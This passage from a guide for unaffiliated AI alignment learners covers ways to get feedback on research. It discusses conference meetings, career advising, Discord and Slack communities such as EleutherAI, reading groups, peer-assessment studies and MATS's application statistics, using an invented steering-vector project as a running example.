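Nanda and Jemima add that less busy people don't need such a careful message. As with cold emails, a junior researcher may be easier to reach than Priya. Some busy people talk to several learners at once. One regular attendee, who kept hearing the same questions, began holding video calls after the conference with groups of three to five people they hadn't managed to meet there.

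There is no ideal number of meetings. An attendee who had only seven meetings at EA Global New York in 2025 found the weekend more relaxing than earlier conferences but came away with fewer useful ideas. Learners also need gaps between meetings, or they will forget by the evening who recommended what.

### What attendees say about the meetings

Attendees have rated their satisfaction with these conferences at an average of 8.6 out of 10 since 2018, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *10 years of EA Global* (2025). They also reported more than 155,000 "meaningful connections", or about 8.6 for each of the 18,000 attendances, and rated the conference as five to six times more valuable than the best alternative use of their time.

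Conference ratings are attendees' own judgements, and many attendees never give one. According to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), 1,596 people attended that conference, and the 523 who rated how likely they were to recommend it gave an average of 9.07 out of 10. If the other 1,073 had all given it a 7, the average would have been 7.7.

A high score may also have little to do with good advice. SEADS analysed surveys from 2016 to 2020 for the organisers and found that people who rated the community-related activities highly were also more likely to recommend the event, but warned that this was only a correlation. Still, somebody could give a conference a 10 because they made friends there, even if nobody said anything useful about their research.

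James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh, from the committee that organised EAGxAustralia 2023, described a stricter test on the EA Forum. They surveyed attendees before the conference and again six months later, without asking what the conference had done for them, and put the same questions to people connected with effective altruism who hadn't attended. One question was how many people in the community the respondent knew well enough to ask a favour.

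Fodor and Tidmarsh found no convincing difference in how the two groups' answers changed. The only significant result was in donations, which they attributed to the timing of the surveys. So attendees report many new connections when asked about the conference, but this survey didn't detect a lasting increase in the number of people they could turn to.

*Case control survey of EAGx attendees* had only 78 participants, and the groups differed from the start. Attendees already knew an average of 12.9 people well enough to ask a favour, compared with 4.9 in the other group. A commenter estimated that a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting a modest effect on a typical question. A null result would therefore occur 77% of the time if there was such an effect and about 95% of the time if there was none. The likelihood ratio is 0.77 / 0.95, or 0.81, so after a null result, someone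 who thought a modest effect was 50% likely should lower their estimate only to 45%.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's events team replied that much of the value probably comes from a few attendees who find a job or a collaborator, and that a survey reporting averages could easily miss them. That is plausible, but it would also mean that a meeting is unlikely to change a typical attendee's career. Neither kind of survey measured whether anyone's research improved.

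### Office hours and matching schemes

A researcher who holds office hours sets aside a regular time for questions, usually on a video call. This takes less effort than arranging separate meetings, and a learner doesn't have to persuade the researcher that she deserves a meeting. She may have to share the hour with other people, so it helps to bring one question that she can explain in two minutes. She can also learn when others ask questions she hadn't thought of.

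In a matching scheme, an organiser collects requests from people who want feedback and pairs them with volunteers. The main problem is finding enough volunteers. Suppose 100 learners sign up and 15 researchers each agree to read two drafts a month. Only 30 learners get a reader in the first month, and the last 10 wait until the fourth, even if nobody new joins. Such schemes also depend heavily on whoever runs them, and a sign-up form can stay online long after that person has moved to another job.

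Before filling in a form, a learner should look for a recent date or a named organiser. If she finds neither, she should write to ask how long a match takes. She should also ask whether the volunteer will read her work beforehand. If they won't, she will spend part of the call describing it, so she should choose a question that doesn't depend on the details.

### Career advising

80,000 Hours gives free career advice to people who want to do good with their work. Its 2026 job advert *Open position* describes the advisers' conversations as largely about AI safety. Each adviser has 10 to 12 conversations a week.

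The application takes about ten minutes. Huon Porteous, who runs the career services team, says it has two substantive questions, about which problems the applicant thinks are most pressing and which careers they are considering. He thinks answering them is worthwhile even for people who don't get a call. He also sets a higher bar for applicants who aren't mainly interested in AI, which should help alignment learners.

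80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* says that software does the first review of applications. Staff may let its decision stand without reading the application if they are confident that it matches the one they would make. Applicants usually hear back within about two weeks and can ask for another review.

80,000 Hours doesn't give an acceptance rate there, but it based the software's criteria on more than 20,000 applications and 6,000 calls, which suggests that roughly three in ten applications led to a call. The estimate is crude because some people have had several calls and the selection criteria have changed over the years. A rejection is weak evidence about a learner's ability, since the staff also judge whether they can help. They once turned down Porteous himself, when he was organising a university group.

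80,000 Hours reports that 95% of the people it has advised would recommend the service to a friend, and that 76% say they changed their plans to something with more impact. It doesn't say alongside these figures how many people answered or how long after their calls. People who apply for career advice are often about to change direction anyway, so some of the 76% would presumably have done so without a call. The 76% figure also relies on people's own judgment that their new plans were better.

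Fewer people report a benefit when asked about a particular job or course. In an earlier survey of people who had used any of 80,000 Hours' services, 1,021 respondents, about half, said the organisation had increased their impact. Only 266, about 13%, reported more than a 30% chance that it had caused them to take a new job or graduate course. Twenty-six said it had reduced their impact, often by demoralising them or leading them into work that didn't suit them.

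Advisers for other careers have had similar trouble measuring their results. Animal Advocacy Careers advises people who want to work on animal welfare. In the discussion of *Why you should apply for career advising*, it said it knew of only eight career changes from its advising in a year when it held 100 calls. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers move into this kind of career, reported on the EA Forum that it had removed a few career changes from its figures because they never happened. A learner choosing an adviser could therefore ask how many of last year's clients are now doing the work they planned to do.

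A career adviser is unlikely to find a mistake in the developer's experiment. According to Porteous, an adviser typically spends about an hour preparing for three hours of calls, or about 20 minutes for an hour-long call. That is enough time to read her plan but not to check her notebook.

A careers adviser can notice why nobody else has checked a learner's work without knowing whether the work is correct. In one public exchange, an adviser told a self-taught researcher that none of the work they had described seemed ready for feedback. The researcher had a finished paper and a video explaining it, but hadn't mentioned either. They had also emailed people whose papers had inspired the work, without clearly asking for criticism. The adviser suggested displaying the paper prominently, publishing the code and asking for feedback outright.

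80,000 Hours also offers an experimental AI adviser that anyone can use without applying. A learner could use it to find weak points in her plan before she talks to a person. She should leave out anything confidential, because the site's administrators may read the conversations.

### What fits into half an hour

A short conversation can help a lot if the other person knows one fact that the learner doesn't, even if they know little about the learner. As an undergraduate, Jemima was planning to study in China when she talked to an expert on covid and China at her first EA Global. After the conversation, she applied to Taiwan instead. China stayed closed that year, so her original plan would have failed.

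Research plans can fail for equally simple reasons. Priya may know that another group tried the same experiment last year, or which paper describes the control the developer needs. She may also know a student who would like to collaborate. She can mention any of these in a minute, while the developer could spend weeks finding them alone.

Checking the work takes much longer. The developer's model produced 100 answers for each version of her experiment. At 15 seconds an answer, Priya would need 25 minutes to read one set, before looking at the code. A proof is just as hard to check in a café, where a confident explanation can make both people overlook a missing step. If the learner needs someone to check details, she can use the meeting to find out who might do it and how much of the work they would want to see.

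Courtesy bias is also likely to be strongest face to face, so "this is really promising" should change the developer's mind very little. She will learn more from asking what Priya would do with the four weekends if the project were hers, because Priya can then say "I'd start something else" without calling the work bad.

### A meeting with one page sent beforehand

Suppose Priya accepts, and the developer sends her this summary two days before they meet, with a graph and a few of the model's answers underneath:

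> I have four free weekends before I apply to programmes. Should I spend them on this project? A "happiness" vector makes a small model agree with more false statements. Agreement rose from 31 in 100 to 46 when a language model wrote my prompts, but only to 39 when I used passages written by people. Random vectors of the same length gave 29 to 34. The vector also raises agreement with true statements, from 80 in 100 to 88, so it may just make the model say yes. I've read all the answers myself, but nobody else has checked them, and I haven't tried a larger model. How would you tell whether the vector only makes the model say yes? If it does, is anything here worth finishing?

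Priya has already read the page, so they can begin with the first question. Without it, the developer might spend ten of their 30 minutes describing the project.

Priya suggests asking the model whether each statement is false, instead of whether it agrees. If the vector only makes the model say yes, the model will call more statements false, including true ones, but if the vector makes it more likely to accept statements as true, it will call fewer of them false. She adds that survey researchers call people's tendency to agree with whatever they are asked "acquiescence", a term the developer has never searched for, and that they have decades of advice on dealing with it.

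When they reach the second question, Priya says kindly that there is "definitely something here". The developer asks whether she would spend another weekend on it herself if the reversed test showed that the model only says yes more often. Priya thinks about it and says no, that she would write it up in a page and move on. She offers to introduce the developer to a colleague who studies how models answer survey questions.

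The developer writes all this down before her next meeting. At home she runs the reversed test, and the model calls 29 of 100 true statements false, up from 21 without the vector. The difference is small but points towards the simpler explanation. She sends Priya the two numbers, accepts the introduction, and spends one weekend on the write-up rather than four weekends on the project.

Priya, though, accepted every number on the page without checking it. If the developer had never fixed her scoring, the two could have had the same pleasant conversation about a mistaken result. The developer still needs someone to check the notebook before she publishes her page.

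## Discord and Slack research communities

Many research communities use the chat apps Discord and Slack, where the developer could look for someone to check her notebook. Each community (called a server on Discord) has channels for different topics. A member posts a question in a channel, and anyone reading can answer it, sometimes within minutes.

### From a question to a joint project

In another invented episode, the developer is tidying her notebook for other people to read. She switches on caching, a setting that speeds up a model by saving its work on earlier text, and her effect shrinks. She posts this in an interpretability channel:

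> My steering vector mostly stops working when I turn on caching. Agreement with false statements is 46/100 with caching off and 35/100 with it on (31 without the vector). The model, prompts and seed are the same, so I expected the same answers. I add the vector at every position from the last token of the prompt onwards. The 12 lines that do this are below, and I've linked the full notebook. What does caching change?

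Someone online replies that, with caching on, the model receives the whole prompt once and then one new token at a time. A one-token input has no position 40, so her code adds nothing and reports no error. The vector therefore steers only the first token of each answer. She rewrites the line and gets 46 again, so she knows the advice was right even though she doesn't know who gave it.

Many conversations would end there, but in this one a second person starts a thread (a side conversation attached to her message) and points out that her bug was an accidental experiment. Steering only the first token gave 35 and steering the whole answer gave 46, so most of the effect comes from steering after the first token. The next day, a third person gives her the check she had been looking for by rerunning the notebook, and finds that eight of her 100 statements appear twice. The three of them could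 then start a joint project to find out which part of the answer matters.

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that works mainly on a public Discord server. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe how one member often starts a project by running the first experiments alone, then recruits volunteers once other people take an interest. The project may then get its own channel and time on EleutherAI's computers. Anyone on the server can read that channel, and people who drop in sometimes help to fix a problem.

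### Which communities admit outsiders

Anyone can join EleutherAI's server, but it isn't aimed at beginners. On its website in late 2026, EleutherAI asked people who want to learn about AI research to "primarily observe". The *Eleuther FAQ* advises newcomers to read the rules and find out who is working on what, then introduce themselves or message the leader of a project they like. One channel lists friendlier servers for people who need the basics, such as the one for the fast.ai course.

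The developer is still learning, but a question with 12 lines of code and three measurements belongs in a research channel. A staff researcher or another hobbyist may answer, because the server doesn't clearly separate employees from volunteers. She can read a person's earlier messages to get some idea of what they know.

The Mech Interp Discord is more specialised. Its founder set it up in 2023 for people who wanted to work on interpretability but couldn't get into AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and hoped members would also share advice and learning resources. Its two moderators have since asked for donations on Manifund, a website that funds charitable projects. They wrote there that they ran the server in their free time, and that it had more than 3,000 members but had never been very active for its size.

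A learner might not guess this from AISafety.com, a directory of AI safety resources. Its editors rate the same server "very active" in *In-person AI safety communities*, but they give that rating to so many communities that it doesn't help much in choosing between them. The dates of the last ten questions in a channel are a better guide.

The same editors call the AI Alignment Slack the biggest real-time online community for people interested in AI safety. Its channels cover general topics, particular fields and local groups, and it has had one for finding study partners. On the directory's front page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, they advertise "thousands of AI safety folks ready to answer questions". Thousands may well have joined, but few of them may actually talk, as in the Mech Interp Discord.

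The smaller servers in the directory include one for Rob Miles's YouTube channel, which hosts general discussion of AI safety, and one for Aether, a research group that studies how to monitor AI models by reading their written reasoning. BlueDot's Slack is open by invitation to people who take or teach its courses, so a learner considering a course can count access to the Slack as one of its benefits.

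### EleutherAI's volunteers

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to build a public copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. According to Phang and colleagues, the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. EleutherAI (2021) published some members' accounts after the first year. A web developer who had joined from Reddit out of boredom spent a month collecting and processing data. A front-end engineer found a role because the machine-learning engineers needed JavaScript and hated writing it. An undergraduate who had only meant to watch went on to write papers and help develop GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's software for training large models.

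All three helped with somebody else's project, so their colleagues had a reason to look at what they produced. None describes asking anyone to review a project of their own. An unaffiliated learner can help with someone else's project more easily than she can persuade a stranger to read her write-up.

Phang and colleagues say they have seen people with little background in computer science become core contributors, or even lead projects, within weeks. They call this evidence anecdotal, and they were writing about their own organisation. They don't say how many others tried and left, and the contributors' accounts come only from people who stayed.

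Many volunteers left. Phang and colleagues describe members who joined a project enthusiastically, then drifted away or delivered their work late or not at all. In 2022 the leaders began leaving too. EleutherAI explains in its second retrospective that several joined or founded companies, and that others followed because they wanted to be where the activity was. Those who remained sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Stella Biderman, who led the recovery, concluded that it is very hard to keep unpaid people while teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

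EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023, when it announced that more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full-time. By late 2026 it had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. More than 200 members are active on the wider server each month, according to EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community*. But a learner who needs an expert depends on a fairly small group, and the people best able to help are also the most likely to get a job elsewhere.

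Members who leave can leave behind useful work for newcomers. Early in 2022, Biderman and two others developed the Tuned Lens, a tool for seeing what a language model would predict at each stage of its processing. One of them started a company, the others were busy, and the project stalled until Nora Belrose took it over. She had got involved after a friend told her about research in one of the EleutherAI server's channels. Finishing the project led her to several new ones, and she credits EleutherAI's volunteers and computing power with making much of her work possible.

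EleutherAI's open server provided little supervision. In 2025 its members noticed that many people with no research experience were offering to help, and that nobody had a system for getting them started. In response, they organised a summer programme of 12 projects led by experienced researchers. *A short retrospective on the EleutherAI Summer of Open AI Research* reports that more than 500 people applied and 142 were accepted. Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 participants (70%) were still active at the end. The programme produced at least four workshop papers.

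Anyone could join EleutherAI's Discord server, but once EleutherAI offered mentors, it had to turn away more than two-thirds of the people who wanted one. The mentoring programme now runs every year. The 2026 edition ran for five weeks on the Discord server and was open to self-taught researchers, according to EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*. One project required six hours a week and others 20 to 30, so the longer ones would have been hard to combine with a full-time job.

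### Chat compared with forum posts

Chat suits debugging because people often need to ask a question before they can help. If somebody asks a learner whether she has caching on, she can reply at once. On a forum, three such exchanges might take a week, and few people would write a post about 12 lines of code.

People are also more willing to show unfinished work in a chat. Phang and colleagues think Discord's association with gaming helps keep the tone light. Researchers on their server share details of their code, partly supported guesses, and failed experiments. A learner who reads along can find out that a method doesn't work before she spends a weekend on it. She might never learn this from published papers.

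The disadvantage is that new messages quickly bury old ones. As an illustration with invented figures, a visitor who reads the latest 50 messages in a channel that gets 200 a day sees only the past six hours. If five people could answer the developer's question, and each looks in once a day at a random time, each has a 25% chance of seeing it. Then:

chance that at least one of them sees it = 1 − 0.75^5 = 76%

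If only one person could answer the question, the chance that they see it is 25%. In a channel with 20 messages a day, the same visitors would read back two and a half days, so all of them would see it. A question about a common coding problem is therefore fine in a busy channel, but a question for one or two specialists belongs in a quieter one that they visit. If nobody answers, the learner can ask again a day or two later at a different hour, and she shouldn't conclude anything about her experiment from the silence.

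Neither EleutherAI's retrospectives nor the paper by Phang and colleagues gives a response rate for newcomers' questions, and no figures have turned up for the other communities. A learner can estimate the rate by scrolling back through a channel and counting how many of the last 20 questions from unfamiliar names got a substantive answer. If 12 did, the estimate is 60%, though with so few questions the underlying rate could easily be 40% or 80%. She will also see what the answered questions looked like.

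Phang and colleagues repeat a saying from open-source software that every bug is easy to find if enough people look. Getting people to look is difficult. In late 2021 EleutherAI left the training records of its largest model open to the public without announcing them, to see who was paying attention. As far as its members could tell, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, whom the other users ignored for more than a week.

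When EleutherAI announced that model in a 2022 blog post, it wrongly reported that the model did worse than a smaller rival on standard tests, because a bug in the code that merged the model's files had lowered its scores. The team found the bug and published corrected figures in the paper, but occasionally still heard from people who thought the model was a disappointment. This is a good reason for learners to share their notebooks in a chat channel before publishing.

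A forum post is still better for the finished result. It has a date, a stable address and room for the methods, and a hiring manager can read it without joining a server. It also helps establish who did the work. Phang and colleagues warn that outsiders can take ideas from a public chat and publish them without credit, a risk EleutherAI considers acceptable for the sake of working in the open. In response, EleutherAI has written up some informal findings on its blog, and a learner can do the same.

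Chat is also a poor place to ask whether a whole research direction is worthwhile. The developer could test the caching advice by changing one line, so it didn't matter who gave it. She can't test a claim like "steering is a dead end" that way, and the person making it may have answered only because they were online.

### Grand theories and AI-written proposals

Moderators have little patience for people who arrive with a theory of everything. *On open-science research labs on discord, and getting more people*, a guide to research servers, describes moderators banning newcomers who seek approval for nonsensical ideas, usually because a chatbot such as ChatGPT sent them. The same happens outside alignment research. In 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, the subreddit's moderators say they had quietly banned a number of people who believed they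 had made an incredible discovery or created a god.

Some communities object to AI-written text even when the claims are modest. The rules of a forum for machine learning students, *Prohibited*, ban unedited chatbot output that doesn't invite technical discussion. The alignment servers don't seem to publish anything as detailed as LessWrong's policy, so a newcomer should check the rules inside each server before posting.

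A serious outsider with an unusual idea can look like a crank for the first few sentences, and a busy moderator may not read any further. The outsider can reduce this risk by posting one result instead of the theory. Many people would stop reading at "a unified account of machine emotion", but they might read "A vector built from English prompts also raised agreement in French, from 30 in 100 to 41. I expected no change. Code below." The second message is narrow enough that someone could show it is wrong.

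She should also write the message herself. According to the guide, experts and newcomers already misunderstand each other, and a message written with ChatGPT's help makes it harder to tell what the newcomer means. In a chat, a follow-up question may arrive in two minutes, and she will struggle to answer it if she relied on a model to think it through.

### Getting answers as a newcomer

The guide's author says that an idea alone usually gets little attention, especially from a newcomer, and recommends showing some progress first, such as code or a strong write-up. Something that other people can run is particularly good. When EleutherAI's members shared a notebook for turning text into images, many people made their own improved versions.

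Before asking, a learner should search the server, since somebody may already have had the same bug. Once she has solved it, she should post the fix to help the next person who searches. She can also answer other people's easier questions, and they may then recognise her name when she asks a harder one.

Joining a project takes more courage. The guide describes newcomers who decide that every project is too difficult and leave, when a week's work would have shown them that they could help. Others never ask for help because they feel like impostors. Members abandon many projects early, so someone who finishes things is valuable even without much experience. The developer could offer to check 200 rows of a dataset by Sunday, a dull task that she can easily do. The project's leader will have to look over the rows before using them, and will probably tell her if she has misunderstood the task.

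## Reading groups and local groups

An unaffiliated learner can meet the same people every week in a facilitated online course, in a reading group that its members run themselves, or in a local or university AI safety group. These people can ask what happened to the test they suggested last time, whereas in a chat channel a different stranger may help each time.

### Course cohorts

A cohort is a small group that takes a course together, with a facilitator who leads the discussion. BlueDot runs the best-known courses, and programmes often recommend them in rejection letters. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, the current technical course is free and takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write for two or three hours before each session, then spend two hours on Zoom with about eight peers and an AI safety expert. They have to apply for a place.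 BlueDot gives no acceptance rate there, but it encourages people who don't quite fit its description to apply anyway.

Those sessions are mainly about the readings. A learner who wants criticism of her own work can get it in the follow-up course, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, which is also free. Each participant spends 25 hours on a project, publishes a write-up, and discusses the work in a weekly one-hour call with about eight peers and an expert. BlueDot gives priority to graduates of the technical course but considers anyone who can show the same knowledge and is comfortable writing code. The developer could reasonably apply without taking the technical course first.

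If nine people share an hour equally, each gets less than seven minutes, which is enough for one question. An earlier BlueDot course ended with a similar project. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that some participants found the feedback sessions useful. Others thought the time was too short, or that their peers worked in different areas and lacked the relevant expertise. Many also got stuck on their code and wanted more help from someone who knew research engineering.

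### Self-run groups and university groups

A paper reading group needs a few people, a paper and a regular time. It costs nothing, and its members decide who can join. Members can practice on published papers by asking what each one claims and which control it lacks, then ask the same questions about a member's draft at every third or fourth meeting.

Reading groups can also lead to joint research. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* describes a reading group for graduate students that averaged about eight people, five of them regulars, and produced one research project.

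University groups usually begin with an introductory course of several weeks, which many base on BlueDot's. *AI Safety University Organizing*, which collects the opinions of organisers from 13 groups, reports that there were about 70 such groups worldwide when it was written. The organisers often reserve reading groups and research projects for members, and many expect members to have finished the introductory course, so a learner who already has a finished experiment may still have to take the course first.

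Learners don't always have to be students to join a university group. Georgia Tech's group accepted 126 of 238 applicants to its technical introductory course in 2025–26, including 15 of the 32 who weren't students. Of those accepted, 48 took part online. The organisers now plan to prioritise in-person cohorts because people seem to stay more engaged in them, so learners who live far away may find fewer places. Other groups may have stricter rules, which learners can check by emailing the organisers.

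A local group can also give feedback informally. Two of the Georgia Tech organisers once met someone called Glenn to hear about his research, and they kept talking. He went on to MATS and is now starting an organisation. The organisers chose this story as an example of success and don't say how many similar conversations had no such result. They hold about four one-to-one meetings with new people every week.

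Organisers have had more trouble supervising research. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an earlier post from the same group, describes a long-standing shortage of qualified mentors. In 2025–26 the organisers tried mentoring six projects themselves. They expect only two to produce something publishable, both late, and they blame everyone's lack of time. The organisers of the 13 groups likewise reported mixed results at best. The developer should therefore expect to find readers for her draft in a local group, but to look elsewhere for a supervisor.

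A learner with no group nearby could start one. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, has handed most of its support for university groups to an organisation called Kairos. Kairos offers organisers money and mentorship through a fellowship, but *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* describes it as being for students. Without funding, a small group can still meet at someone's home to read drafts.

### An hour on one draft

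A group will probably keep discussing papers unless it sets aside time for its members' own work. The format below takes an hour for an author and five readers. Nobody seems to have tested this exact version, but its main idea comes from Parenthetically Speaking's *Conference Discussion Format*, in which listeners discuss a talk among themselves, without the speaker taking part, before they ask questions.

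1. Three days ahead, the author sends two pages, the code, and the decision she needs to make. One reader agrees to run the code.
2. At the meeting, the readers take five minutes to write down, without talking, what the draft claims and which step is weakest.
3. For the next 15 minutes, they read out their answers in turn and explain them. The author takes notes and doesn't speak, even if somebody has misunderstood her.
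4. The author answers for half an hour, starting with the misunderstandings, and the others can argue back.
5. In the last ten minutes, they list the changes she will make and the tests she will run. The next meeting starts with the results.

If the author speaks first, she will explain what she meant, and the group won't find out whether the draft explains it. The readers write down their comments before they talk because otherwise four of them may just agree with whoever speaks first.

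People often turn up without having done the reading. A facilitator's guide that BlueDot Impact published in August 2026 describes letting unprepared participants listen in silence. They were still disruptive and often came unprepared the next time too, so the facilitator now asks them to reschedule. University organisers voted nine to two for doing the readings during the session instead. A group can easily read two pages together in ten minutes, though somebody still has to run the notebook beforehand.

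Suppose the developer brings her page on the happiness vector, which she now thinks makes the model say "yes" more often whatever the question. One reader summarizes her claim as "happy models believe more false things", so she needs a better title. Another points out that she has never tried subtracting the vector, which should make the model say "no" more often. The reader who ran the notebook reports that it stops at the third cell because it needs a file that exists only on the developer's laptop.

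A fourth reader thinks the reversed test is the weakest step, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as 29 versus 21 out of 100 about one time in five. The developer makes a note to run the test on 500 statements.

### Research on peer assessment

Education researchers call students judging each other's work "peer assessment". Double and colleagues (2020) pooled 54 studies that compared it with something else. Students who took part in peer assessment did better afterwards by an average of 0.31 standard deviations, which would put the average participant ahead of about 62% of the comparison students. Clearing House Unterricht's *When students assess each other* (2023) breaks these results down by type of study.

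The advantage was nearly as large (0.27) over students assessed by their teachers. It was 0.23 over students who assessed their own work, but that difference could be due to chance. The average effect was 0.21 among university students, the closest match to adult learners.

*The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing*, a meta-analysis of 24 studies, found a much larger effect. The advantage of peer feedback over no feedback was 0.91, with a plausible range from 0.41 to 1.42, and its advantage over self-assessment was 0.33. Peers' and teachers' feedback led to similar improvements, although the estimate was so imprecise that either could be considerably better. The researchers warn that few well-controlled studies exist so far, so the smaller figures from Double and colleagues are a safer guide.

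Even those figures may be too high. Most of the studies assigned whole classes, rather than individual students, to peer assessment, and all but one of these analysed the results as if students had been assigned individually. A better teacher in one classroom could therefore explain some of the gain.

The students also had advantages that a reading group lacks. A teacher who knew what a good answer looked like had set the task, and most of the students had a marking guide, which nobody has for a new experiment on steering vectors. Double and colleagues caution that peer assessment might do harm when a task is new and the students know too little about it. Beginners in a self-run group probably benefit modestly from reading each other's drafts, but these studies don't show how much.

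Some of the benefit may come from giving feedback. In most of the studies, students both gave and received it, so Double and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. They cite one experiment, by Lundstrom and Baker, in which students who assessed other people's writing improved their own more than students whose writing was assessed. The developer therefore has a reason to attend even when she has nothing to show, because looking for the weakest step in other people's drafts may help her find it sooner in her own.

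### When everyone makes the same mistake

Beginners often learn from the same tutorials, so they may share the same misconceptions. If nobody in the group knows that the first token distorts the averages, nobody will ask about it, and the developer could leave more confident in a wrong result.

Students tend to agree with their teachers about which work is better. Double and colleagues cite three meta-analyses that found correlations of 0.63 to 0.69 between peers' and teachers' marks. But a class could rank essays in the right order even if every student missed the same error.

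Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all errors are of a kind the group knows about, and that each of five peers has a 30% chance of noticing any one of these and no chance of noticing the rest.

chance that five peers catch an error = 0.5 × (1 − 0.7^5) = 42%

With ten peers the chance is 49%, and adding more could not raise it above 50%. If the group instead adds one outsider who has a 30% chance of noticing either kind, the chance rises from 42% to 59%. The outsider doesn't have to be senior. A survey researcher who had never trained a neural network could have warned the developer's group about acquiescence before Priya did.

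The group's approval is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the developer thought her draft had a 50% chance of containing an error. If the five original peers never raise false alarms and find nothing, she should lower that estimate only to 37%.

The group can still help with unclear claims, missing controls and broken code. Careful readers can find these in the draft and the notebook without knowing much about the field, as four of them did with the developer's page. They are less able to judge whether a result is new or important, or whether other researchers tried the approach years ago and gave up. The developer can take those questions to an expert after the group has helped her fix the rest.

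Listeners who share an author's mistakes can still help, because the listener doesn't always have to find the error. An author who says aloud "and then I count every answer that begins with Yes" may stop and wonder about the answers that begin with "Yes, but". Programmers sometimes explain their code line by line to a rubber duck for the same reason. Jones reports that BlueDot kept reusing a course activity called "teach-swap-explain" because its staff thought it taught concepts very well, and that several participants praised it. This is encouraging, although learning a concept is different from finding a bug.

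Explaining work aloud helps only with errors that the author can recognise once she hears herself describe them, so explaining it to a rubber duck would not teach the developer about the first token.

### How many people stay

Groups lose members quickly. By the end of the Georgia Tech group's introductory courses in 2025–26, technical cohorts had shrunk to about half their starting size and policy cohorts to 85%. The year before, fewer than a fifth of participants became engaged members. The group also ran more demanding self-study cohorts, with mentoring on request, for about 40 people. Only two of those people still work with the organisers, who have closed the scheme.

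The latest completion figures found for BlueDot are from June 2024, when 50% of participants submitted a project, up from 36% three months earlier. BlueDot had kept people in the same cohorts, added templates and made its peer feedback requirements more explicit, all at once, so it can't tell which change helped. It rated 56% of the submissions as high quality, so 28% of all participants submitted a high-quality project.

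Some organisers try to discourage quitting. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* concludes that the group's project sprint should have been compulsory from the start. One Australian course took a bond of A$150 from each participant and paid back A$165 to those who attended at least 10 of 14 sessions and completed a project. All 19 people who finished answered the final survey, and the course got high ratings, but people who drop out of a course may well think less of it.

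Organisers also write most of these evaluations themselves. Georgia Tech's group reports that more than 15 members went on to paid fellowships and full-time jobs. It also says that nearly all its most successful members had shown an early interest in AI safety, and that it spends most of its time on the most promising people. Some of these members would presumably have succeeded without the group. None of the evaluations measured whether members' experiments got better.

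Georgia Tech's organisers think discussions work best with five or six people, and they recommend starting a technical cohort with 10 to 12. A learner who wants five readers for a draft should probably invite ten.

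## What programme applications test and what applicants get back

A programme decides what to ask of every applicant, whereas a reading group discusses whatever its members bring. A language model may well be the first to assess an application.

### MATS's selection for summer 2026

The most detailed public record of a programme's selection process is a website dated 10 May 2026, with 31 analyses of applications to MATS. It names no author, but it apparently comes from MATS (2026) itself, since it uses MATS's application data and recommends changes to the next round. Its count of 126 offers is consistent with the 120 fellows announced in MATS's *Summer 2026*.

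The full counts are in MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | A language model |
| Reached the stream stage | 804 | 36.5% | Mainly a score built from a language model's grades |
| At least one stream took an interest | 519 | 23.6% | The streams |
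| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% | The streams |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | The streams' rankings and the number of places |

At the first stage, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and picked broad research tracks. A language model rejected only those who clearly fell short of a minimum. At the second stage, a model graded applicants' materials against written criteria, which removed 1,187 people, more than any other step. Together, the two stages account for about two-thirds of everyone who got no offer, and a human may never have read many of the applications rejected at these stages.

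According to the website's description, roughly the top 600 scorers advance, but the figure in its table is 804. The smaller number may refer only to the empirical track, which is for people who want to run experiments. That track sent 638 people to the streams.

For that track, MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for the score. Research skills count for 50%, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. The technical part is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The research score is then multiplied by 1, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matches their chosen streams.

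Suppose the developer gets 7 out of 10 for research and 6 for soft skills, and 6, 9 and 4 for the three technical skills (all invented figures). If the model considers her experience a direct match:

technical score = 0.50 × 6 + 0.30 × 9 + 0.20 × 4 = 6.5

total = 0.50 × 7 × 1 + 0.35 × 6.5 + 0.15 × 6 = 6.7

If it considers her experience distant, the total drops to 5.3. She would lose less by scoring zero in both mathematics and soft skills. An applicant with one project on steering vectors therefore has a good reason to choose streams that work on something similar, and to explain the connection if it isn't obvious.

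The model also produced a recommendation for or against each applicant for each stream. According to MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, the people selecting for each stream saw these recommendations but made their own decisions. They ranked only about 3% of the applicants recommended to them and almost none of those the model had recommended against. The near-absence of rankings against the model's recommendations is limited evidence of its accuracy, because the selectors may have been following them.

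At the stream stage, interpretability mentors gave the most weight to mathematics and relevant research. Mentors in AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted, preferred software engineering and soft skills. The developer might therefore do better with a control mentor than with the interpretability researchers whose papers she has been reading.

Of the 189 people whom a stream ranked, 63 went on the waiting list. These 63 are the clearest examples of applicants who were judged good enough but turned away for lack of places.

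MATS changed its application process for the cohort that starts in January 2027. The first form now includes a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track then take one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill before they choose streams. Mentors still rank applicants, and a matching process combines those rankings with the applicants' own preferences.

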